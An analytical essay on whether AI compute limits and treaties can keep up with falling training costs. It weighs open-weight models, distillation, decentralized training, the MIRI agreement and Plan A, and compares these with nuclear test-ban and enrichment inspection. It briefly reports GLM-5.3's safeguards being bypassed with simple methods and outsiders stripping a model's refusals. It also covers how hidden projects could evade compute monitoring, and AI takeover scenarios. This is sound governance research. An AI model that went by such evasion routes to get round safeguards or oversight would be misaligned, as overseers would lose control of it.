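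None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for the researchers, including Z.ai, refused a request or stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their activity otherwise looked the same as a real attack. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, using simple methods that failed against Claude models. The older GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks (the latter having both medical and military uses) set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

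Stronger refusals would not help for long, because anyone who has the weights can train a model out of refusing. Within about a week of GLM-5.3-Flash's release, outsiders had published a version with the refusals removed. Moonshot instead measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A missing ability should be harder to restore than a suppressed one, but further training could still restore it. A treaty also couldn't rely on every developer choosing to weaken its own product.

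Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that officials have largely given up on keeping such abilities from criminals. Uren agrees with that position, which leaves better defences as the main protection.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

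Distillation is one reason the followers stay so close. A developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays for the queries and a training run that can be much smaller, because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the research, failed experiments and long reinforcement learning that made those answers good.

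On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

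People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. If Washington is right, blocking distillation should make the lag grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still immature chip industry and the crackdown on distillation. The lag has not grown so far on Raschka's measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days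 behind in November, two months after the advisory. But Moonshot could have collected its training data before American companies tightened their rules, so the next few releases will be better evidence.

Distillation is hard to detect by monitoring hardware. The copying developer's training run might stay under the threshold, and its queries reach the stronger model's data centre mixed in with those of ordinary customers. Even inspectors at both sites might miss the connection. The company selling access to the stronger model has the best chance of noticing, from its records of who asked what, so a regime meant to detect distillation needs those records as well as chip counts.

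Distillation is also limited because the copied answers are only as good as the model that gave them. It is therefore mostly a way of catching up, and it works only while someone else is ahead and selling access.

### Training over many sites

A developer may also not need a large building to train a model. In a data centre, thousands of chips normally exchange results many times a minute over very fast cables. Researchers have found ways for groups of chips to work separately and only occasionally exchange compressed summaries, which an ordinary internet connection can handle.

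Lidin and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what was then the largest training run of this kind. Participants around the world, whom nobody had vetted beforehand, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The usual rule of thumb for training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half of what the MIRI agreement would allow, and the equivalent of about 120 H100s working for 90 days. The authors report that the model performs about as well as models trained in a single data centre with similar compute.

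This run was about 200 times smaller than one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Sevilla (2025), of Epoch AI, had estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that the largest decentralized runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, but were growing about 20-fold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold. Much of that growth came from starting very small, so it will probably slow. If decentralized runs grew no further, a g of 3 would close a 200-fold gap with today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in a little under five years. If they also kept growing 20-fold a year, the gap would close in about 16 months.

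Volunteers with gaming cards are further behind. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's peak speed but only 24 gigabytes of memory, and home internet connections are slow. Gaming cards are more useful for jobs that split into independent pieces. In reinforcement learning, for example, many computers can attempt tasks separately and send back the results. Prime Intellect (2025), an American start-up, did this in *INTELLECT-2* with computers around the world, starting from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, but the finished model was only slightly better than the original.

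Spread-out training removes the best clue for a regime that searches for buildings, because no satellite image shows that 50 small sites are working on the same model. It weakens chip tracking less, because large runs still need data-centre chips. Training secretly across many sites is also harder than the open projects suggest. The Covenant-72B project could recruit strangers because it advertised. A government hiding a forbidden run would have to control every site itself, and each one would add staff who might talk. Gaming cards are the weakest point, since most proposed tracking systems would leave them out and there are far too many to follow.

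### Which dangers still need a large site

Misusing an existing model now takes anywhere from one personal computer to a few dozen chips. Hardware monitoring can delay misuse by stopping someone from training the next model, but it cannot affect models that people have already downloaded. The danger is worst where attackers have a lasting advantage. Better models can help defenders in cybersecurity, but Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have a better model.

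Building a system beyond the frontier still takes a great deal of hardware. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At two dollars an hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the whole quarter. Some of this compute served customers, but even a tenth of it would be about nine times the 25,700 chips used in a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A hidden site could reproduce a known training method with far fewer chips, but it would need many more to find the next one. Facility monitoring can therefore last longer than the browser test suggests if the main worry is AI that nobody can control and such a system has to be well beyond today's best.

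Open-weight models blur this distinction because a developer can start from one instead of training a new model. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, keeping the 2.8-trillion-parameter base of Kimi K3, changing part of the design and adding a great deal of reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Anyone with enough chips could have done the same, because K3's weights were public. A violator who did so would skip pre-training, so the chip counts in the earlier tables, which assume a model trained from scratch, are too high for that case. It isn't clear how much too high, because Moonshot hasn't said how much compute the additional training took.

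A treaty therefore has to specify whether the FLOP used to train a downloaded model count towards the threshold. If they don't, a developer can legally improve a model trained far above the threshold, as long as the new run stays below it. If they do, a hospital that fine-tunes a large open-weight model to read its own records breaks the ban.

The starting date also matters because open models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months. By the time inspections begin, anyone will probably be able to download a model as capable as the best closed models were when negotiations opened, unless developers stop publishing weights. By the time of Plan A's 2029 deal, people could have downloaded models that do nearly everything the best models of 2028 can do.

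## Choose how the agreement responds to falling requirements

If the compute needed for dangerous capability keeps falling and the agreement stays the same, its limits will stop working within a few years. The parties can put this off by moving the thresholds, by slowing the research that lowers the requirement, or by controlling how much hardware exists and what its owners do with it. All of these are burdensome, and some of the measures that weaken hidden projects would make things worse if the agreement collapsed.

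### Lower the thresholds as methods improve

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and the risk it is meant to represent. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated from past investment trends and projected that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from a few that year to over 200 by 2030. It thought this could make the threshold hard to use. If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, regulators would miss some of the strongest models while checking weaker ones trained with more compute.

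Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The technical body's staff could also test legally trained models to learn how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute, but these tests would not reveal methods that a violator had found and kept secret.

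The 16-chip limit is the hardest number to keep useful. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s do about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, a sixteenth of the amount the agreement bans. Those chips could match in 90 days what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today after a little over four years at a g of 1.9, about two and a half years at a g of 3, or about 15 months at a g of 10.

These dates assume 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast, and the agreement would count each 8-bit operation in full. With 8-bit arithmetic, the 90-day run fits after 1.9 years. A violator willing to train for a year would have to wait only about 15 months with 16-bit arithmetic and less than eight months with 8-bit.

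Crossing this line would not be a disaster in itself, because Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a level at which they expect models trained with 2025 methods to be safe. But unmonitored groups could then build models that the agreement forbids everyone else to build, and the models they could build would become more capable every year.

Scher and colleagues suggest the parties might have to cut the limit from 16 chips to eight. At a g of 3, this would gain them less than eight months. To keep up with the efficiency rate, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than a single H100 during the third year. After three and a half years, it would have to cover a single RTX 4090 gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They chose 16 chips partly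 because smaller groups are hard to find.

Meanwhile, the hardware is getting cheaper. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, faster than the older estimate used above. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $185,000 after two and a half years, so more people could afford a cluster of this size just as it became dangerous to leave such clusters unmonitored.

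Lower thresholds also burden people who follow the rules. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP. Three H100s can do a run of that size in 90 days. If the threshold fell threefold in a year, one H100 could reach it in the same time, and inspectors would be approving the work of ordinary university groups. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but someone would have to check that each project stayed within its exception.

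The agreement has a separate limit for models that existed before it began. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 such models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A hospital could therefore adapt a large open-weight model to its own records without breaking the ban. But 16 H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in about five months, so unmonitored groups could already exceed this limit.

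### Restrict research that makes training cheaper

Lowering the thresholds does not slow the efficiency rate, so the MIRI agreement would also restrict research. Limits on compute alone would still let AI improve through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect steady progress at a g of 3 to make ordinary computers dangerous eventually. They worry especially about sudden jumps like the transformer, which might give the parties little warning. They also fear that researchers will find an alternative to deep learning that needs so much less hardware that chip limits would hardly affect it.

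The restrictions would cover research on methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for training across many unmonitored sites. They would also cover research on better AI chips and better ways of making them, because efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

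The argument that governments could enforce this depends on few people having the skills. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six developers for recent models, and estimated that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total. They think only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute. Looser definitions include many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that "thousands or tens of thousands" of people could contribute to the restricted research.

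Each government would keep in touch with researchers in related fields, punish violations, and run a secure channel for anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. The United States and China would interview former AI researchers, follow where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Inspectors would read the code of every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to check that it used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

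Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Nobody knows whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. The government brought a test case in 1979 over plans to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped it. Scher and colleagues also cite the arms-export rules that held back private work on encryption until 1996. That precedent is less encouraging because the RSA encryption method had been public since the 1970s.

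Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, raised a different problem in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. A commenter wanted to restrict advanced methods to researchers with security clearances, arguing that AI has advanced mainly because companies gave their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and companies' safety claims, though he was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the harm. Another participant asked what would happen if both governments saw an extremely efficient method and each could use it in secret. The first commenter conceded that this would probably still end in extinction and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

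The scope of the ban would also cause problems. A method for training a medical model on fewer scans may also work for training a language model on less text. Officials would have to decide such cases one at a time, and cautious scientists would probably avoid much harmless research. Scher and colleagues think their own definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers.

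Enforcement is the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach without anyone noticing, and Barnett's count showed that some past discoveries needed little computation. The headcounts are also from 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged existing models too weak to contribute much to AI research. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true. A violator with a downloaded model and a few dozen chips might now do some of the forbidden work without hiring anyone on the inspectors' lists. Scher and colleagues warned that if models improved before an agreement began, supervising how people use existing models could become much harder, or even impossible.

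A research ban would still end most publication and most work at the leading companies, which should slow progress considerably. For the 16-chip limit to last ten years, g would have to average about 1.3. By the rough estimate above, a hidden site working alone might reach a g of 1.5 to 2, in which case the limit would last four to seven years. The ban could therefore double the limit's useful life or more, but probably couldn't make it permanent.

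### Publish the research and monitor the chips

The AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite. Plan A would publish all AI research and get most of its progress from monitored chips, because chips, unlike algorithms, don't leak. Its aim also differs from MIRI's. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the delay lasts until 2040.

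In the AI Futures Project's scenario, outsiders can read a company's training code and run the same experiments as its staff, but nobody can copy the model weights, and even the company's own researchers can't see them. If a government objects to a line of research, the countries discuss it and may ban it. According to Rodriguez and Cox's account of an interview with Kokotajlo, the countries also limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. A company that must publish each discovery has less to gain from racing to the next one, which should help keep g down.

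Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, thinks full research transparency would make AI far easier to govern. She had just helped run METR's months-long assessment of the risks at several AI companies. METR had to connect each question to a specific danger in advance, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies chose what to remove. Under full transparency, scientists could look first and decide afterwards what mattered. Researchers at rival companies would also notice violations, so rule-makers wouldn't have to foresee every loophole.

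Cotra doubts that this will happen, because governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Inspectors could still check compute under that system, but they would have much more trouble judging whether a new method made a small site dangerous.

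*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, supports public knowledge of how AI works but objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute, but not how they would agree on what to ban. This is a serious gap because the plan depends on holding back efficient algorithms. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about a new method, hidden projects could use it while the two governments argued.

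In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed, the compute built up in the meantime would speed up an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan might therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times as fast) and a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

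The figures are very uncertain. Larsen estimates that a tenfold change in compute has about a sixfold effect, with an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 8. Over the four tenfold increases to 2040, that range gives a speed-up of 150-fold to about 4,100-fold. These figures probably overstate the danger, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a developer has. But even a tenfold speed-up would leave governments very little time to react. A violator could also immediately use every published method that the countries had banned.

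Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and disable its chips.

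Davidson doubts that this would deter anyone for long. Inspectors might take days to confirm a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its new model and methods to a safe place. The violator could also defend its data centres, or disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand. The injured country might decide not to retaliate, because it would lose its own data centres. To stop the violator from rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the strike without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then cause the same destruction.

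Davidson prefers to freeze the amount of hardware at first and let capability grow slowly through better software. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, which is much easier than persuading owners to destroy them. Larsen agrees that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. However, a small model with better software may reason in ways that people can't read, while a large one can more easily reason in plain text. Software also leaks, a problem Davidson would reduce by favouring algorithms that work only at large scale and by designing legal software to run badly on hidden projects' hardware. Even so, improving AI through software raises g, and any leaked method would help bring a dangerous run below the detection floor. The freeze would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous, but hidden sites would become dangerous sooner.

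On 5 December 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, backslashN objected that Plan A could safely publish algorithms only if inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN thought this condition might soon fail or might already have failed. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that hidden projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so the pause could not last as long. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need.

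The disclosure matters more for small hidden projects than for a large one. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the scenario's median estimate of what China could hide, already had enough chips for a single training run and is limited by the compute it needs for research. But a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes less than two per cent of that stock, so Plan A now has to account for much smaller groups that could apply published methods. The disclosure also suggests that algorithms improve more easily than Plan A assumed. If so, the countries will find it harder to slow algorithmic progress, and the estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade looks too long.

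Plan A's timetable also depends on unusually good government. According to Astral Codex Ten, America "makes only good choices" in the scenario, while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when it has a reason to.

### Reduce the number of chips

Both the MIRI agreement and Plan A let people keep using chips under supervision. Governments could instead halt chip production, destroy some existing chips, or close the factories and the companies that equip them. Larsen lists a mild version of this among the plans worth working out in detail. Countries would limit how many AI chips they own or add each year, much as earlier treaties limited weapons.

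The strongest reason for doing this is that a country that left the agreement would take much longer to become dangerous. With a million working H100-equivalents, a government could in principle do 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. If the chips and their supply chain were gone, Scher and colleagues think it might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and that the work would be hard to hide. They assume that algorithms don't improve much in the meantime, which matters because a more efficient method would need fewer chips and therefore a smaller factory.

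Scher and colleagues nevertheless chose to keep the chips. They think inspectors can track and supervise them, and that the extra safety would not justify shutting off every AI service. Letting countries keep chips under inspection also gives them a reason to join. The parties could still cap yearly production so that factories mostly replaced worn-out chips. If they halted production, the stock would shrink on its own because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years.

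Dismantling the supply chain would be enormously expensive, and the cost is growing. By the rough update above, factories made almost two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in the past year. The industry would also resist. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the companies would have far more to lose from dismantling the supply chain.

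A hidden project also benefits more when legal researchers have fewer chips. In Plan A, legal researchers have 200 times as many chips as the secret project. If governments destroyed 99 per cent of the legal chips, their advantage would shrink to two to one. The hidden project could then spend years improving its algorithms with nobody far enough ahead to contain it.

Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Which view is right depends on how the legal chips are used. If legal developers keep building stronger AI, as in Plan A, their lead offers some protection, and destroying their chips would give that up. If they have halted, a large legal stock gives them much less of a lead over a hidden project. It also leaves a government that quits the agreement with everything it needs to resume development. Dismantling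 therefore fits a halt much better than Plan A, but only after a very thorough search for hidden chips.

A deep cut would probably also lower g, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the scenario's production, wrote that heavily restricting the supply of compute without trying to stop algorithmic progress might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation. At a g of 3, a tenfold cut in the chips available to any one developer would offset only about two years of progress, so most of the 15 to 30 years would have to come from slower research.

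### Cap the compute spent on improving AI

The measure that companies could adopt soonest limits how they use their chips, not how many they have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Each company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. In the paper's example, 64 per cent of the compute goes to improving capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers. The company would then cut the share for improving capabilities and move those chips to serving customers, safety research and checks for misuse.

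Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say the delay is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over. They think governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or a halt like MIRI's.

The estimate is plausible but may be too high. A cut from 64 to 15 per cent leaves a little under a quarter of the compute. If a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, this cut would slow it about threefold, and six months of research would take a year and a half. The equation Tadepalli used gives a slowdown of only 1.9-fold, so the same research would take just under a year. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because the cap would also cover the AI systems that do much of the research labour.

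The benefit would also wear off, because the cap is a share of each company's compute and companies keep buying chips. If a company's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, then within about 15 months it would be using as much compute on capabilities as it did before the cap. To last, the cap would have to be a fixed amount of compute, or the share would have to fall every year.

Auditors would have trouble sorting work into these categories. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are hard to classify. Companies would have an incentive to describe research as safety work or customer service. They also train on some of the answers they give customers, so serving customers helps improve their models too.

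A cap on large companies would not address undeclared facilities or open-weight models. However, it would create records that a stricter agreement could use later and let companies that want to slow down prove to their rivals that they have.

### How the options fit together

Some of these measures work well together and others conflict. Lower thresholds need to be paired with research restrictions, or the chip limit will soon cover home computers. Lower thresholds would also fit badly with Plan A's publication of all research, because anyone with a small unmonitored cluster could use the newest methods. Companies could cap capabilities research before either plan begins. Designers who mainly fear a hidden project have reason to keep legal compute large and growing, while those who mainly fear that a government will leave the agreement have reason to keep it small.

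| Option | Efficiency rate (g) | Detection | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the thresholds | No direct effect | Gets harder each year; at a g of 3, the 16-chip limit has to fall below one chip in the third year | Inspectors must approve smaller and smaller projects, and either major power can veto a change |
| Restrict research | Falls, but probably not to the 1.3 needed for ten years | Inspectors must watch people and the use of existing models, as well as chips | Scientists lose freedom to publish and teach; companies stop most frontier work |
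| Publish research and let monitored compute grow (Plan A) | Stays low only if governments agree to ban efficient methods | Easier at declared sites; hidden sites can use everything published | Companies lose their secrets, the US loses much of its lead, and a collapse becomes more dangerous |
| Cut the chip stock or its supply chain | Probably falls, because researchers have fewer chips | Fewer legal sites to supervise, but each hidden chip matters more | Countries lose AI services and a major industry; a country that quits needs years to rebuild |
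| Cap the share of compute spent on capabilities | Slows at the companies that take part, for about a year | Creates audited records but doesn't find hidden sites | Companies give up research speed and keep serving customers |

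## Compare with arms control regimes that faced harder detection

Diplomats have negotiated arms control before when inspectors might not be able to detect violations. In 1963 a small underground nuclear test could pass for an earthquake, so governments left underground tests out of that year's test ban treaty. Around the same time, engineers were learning to enrich uranium for bombs in plants the size of a school cafeteria instead of a factory covering 44 acres. Governments responded much later, giving inspectors wider powers after Iraq had come close to building a bomb in secret.

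Panda and McKeon (2026) write in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the two cases involve different kinds of checking, which writers on AI often confuse. A test ban is a promise between rival states that monitor each other. For enrichment, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need both kinds of checking.

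### Nuclear tests that looked like earthquakes

Distant seismometers can pick up the tremor from an underground nuclear explosion, but in the 1950s scientists could not always tell it from an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would look just like a deep explosion of about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the experts proposed about 180 teams around the world to inspect such events. A team would have to search 100 to 200 square kilometres each time, because the instruments could not give an exact location.

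The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems in the talks. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961.

The argument narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In August 1960 the Soviets offered three visits and the Americans wanted 20. A chronology in Time records that the Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", and returned with an offer of two or three in early 1963. By then the Americans had come down to seven. Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, told Kennedy that the US government had considered five or six but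 had no evidence that the Soviets would accept them. Each side's number, which no seismologist had derived, was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, signalled that he would accept a nuclear test ban that exempted underground tests, an alternative the Western powers had long favoured, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and both sides went on testing underground.

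The United States and the Soviet Union closed the gap in verification in stages. A 1974 treaty capped their underground tests at 150 kilotons, the nearest nuclear equivalent to a compute threshold. Arguments over Soviet cheating were still holding up the treaty in the Senate during the Reagan administration, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

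The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 finally banned nuclear explosions of every size. An international Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades developing and testing methods to verify such a ban. The treaty's network of about 300 stations measures vibrations in the ground, sea and air and collects radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, as Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

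Very small nuclear tests are still hard to verify. Inspectors have no right to visit a suspicious site at short notice because nine states whose ratification the treaty needs, including the United States, have not ratified it (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). This year Washington accused China of a very low-yield test in June 2020, and the seismic data can neither confirm nor rule it out. A country can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. At the end of September American officials blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate such a test and learn to recognise one (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed on-site inspections in Namibia (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства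 допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests. This meant waiting 33 years for a complete ban, but it gave seismologists time to improve detection. They could catch up because a five-kiloton explosion in the same rock shakes the ground as hard now as it did then. If an AI agreement left out small training runs, inspectors would have more trouble catching up, because the runs they needed to detect would keep getting smaller.

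A country learns much less from a nuclear test small enough to escape detection than from a full-sized one, whereas small AI sites become more useful every year as algorithms improve.

### Uranium plants that fit in a cafeteria

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and bomb-makers usually want about 90 per cent. The older enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through many porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 molecules pass through a little more often. A centrifuge uses about a tenth as much energy. It spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift to the wall, and operators draw off the lighter gas nearer the middle.

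The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed about 12,000 people at its peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year and ran on a single diesel generator. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes an article in which R. Scott Kemp put the cost of such a plant in 2014 at as little as $20 million. Oak Ridge could supply far more than one bomb a year, but a country seeking its first bomb needs only the small plant.

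Much of the knowledge about centrifuges spread through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who designed a reliable bearing for them while a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956 and persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, and plants in the United States and Europe followed, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

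Centrifuge plants also release very little for outsiders to detect. The gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so a leaking pipe draws air in rather than letting uranium out. Lasers could shrink the plants further. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) describes a calculation that a laser laboratory of 15 by 20 metres could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

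### How inspectors got wider powers

From the 1970s the IAEA inspected the nuclear sites that governments declared, but its standard agreements gave it almost no means of looking for undeclared ones. Experts Baker cites think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants and doubted that many countries could build a whole fuel cycle alone. The negotiators also knew that governments would not let inspectors go wherever they liked.

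Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under these agreements without the IAEA noticing. In Iraq the work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and outsiders discovered how far it had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Baker found four countries where inspectors investigated secret sites, and the IAEA's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. Intelligence agencies provided most or all of the leads in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council.

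The discovery in Iraq persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. Under the Additional Protocol, which each country signs separately, governments must also declare related work such as making centrifuges and mining uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually with a day's notice. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for uranium particles that do not occur in nature. In Iran they found such particles at all three suspect sites they sampled.

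More than half of the countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons have adopted the protocol, but many have not. Of the 132 countries where it was in force in 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 for undeclared activity. Baker knows of no country that has built a secret fuel plant while under the protocol, but calls the protocol nearly untested because hardly any country is known to have tried.

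### The amount needed for a bomb stays the same

Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller, but a bomb still needs as much uranium as before. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one weapon. Critics think that a half to an eighth of those amounts could be enough. Better enrichment plants don't change the amount needed, which depends on physics and the design of the bomb. A hidden plant must also obtain raw material, which the IAEA puts at ten tonnes of natural uranium per weapon. Inspectors can therefore keep weighing material against roughly the same figures for decades.

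AI inspectors have no such fixed threshold. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell threefold each year, as the compute needed for a fixed capability does at an efficiency rate of 3, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would become about 100 grams in five years. Inspectors would then be looking for amounts that a large plant can lose track of through ordinary measurement error.

The nuclear inspection system has had trouble adapting to the speed of centrifuges. The IAEA inspects most material every one, three or twelve months, intervals meant to catch a theft before anyone could finish a bomb. Critics call these intervals outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster, and the IAEA now makes some short-notice visits to enrichment plants. AI inspectors would have to revise both the interval and the amount they try to detect.

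Inspectors of AI hardware would have no equivalent of the cloth swipes that nuclear inspectors use to collect traces of uranium, because chips leave no distinctive particles behind. The main advantage of monitoring chips is that very few companies can make advanced ones, while uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places.

### What Baker's optimism assumes

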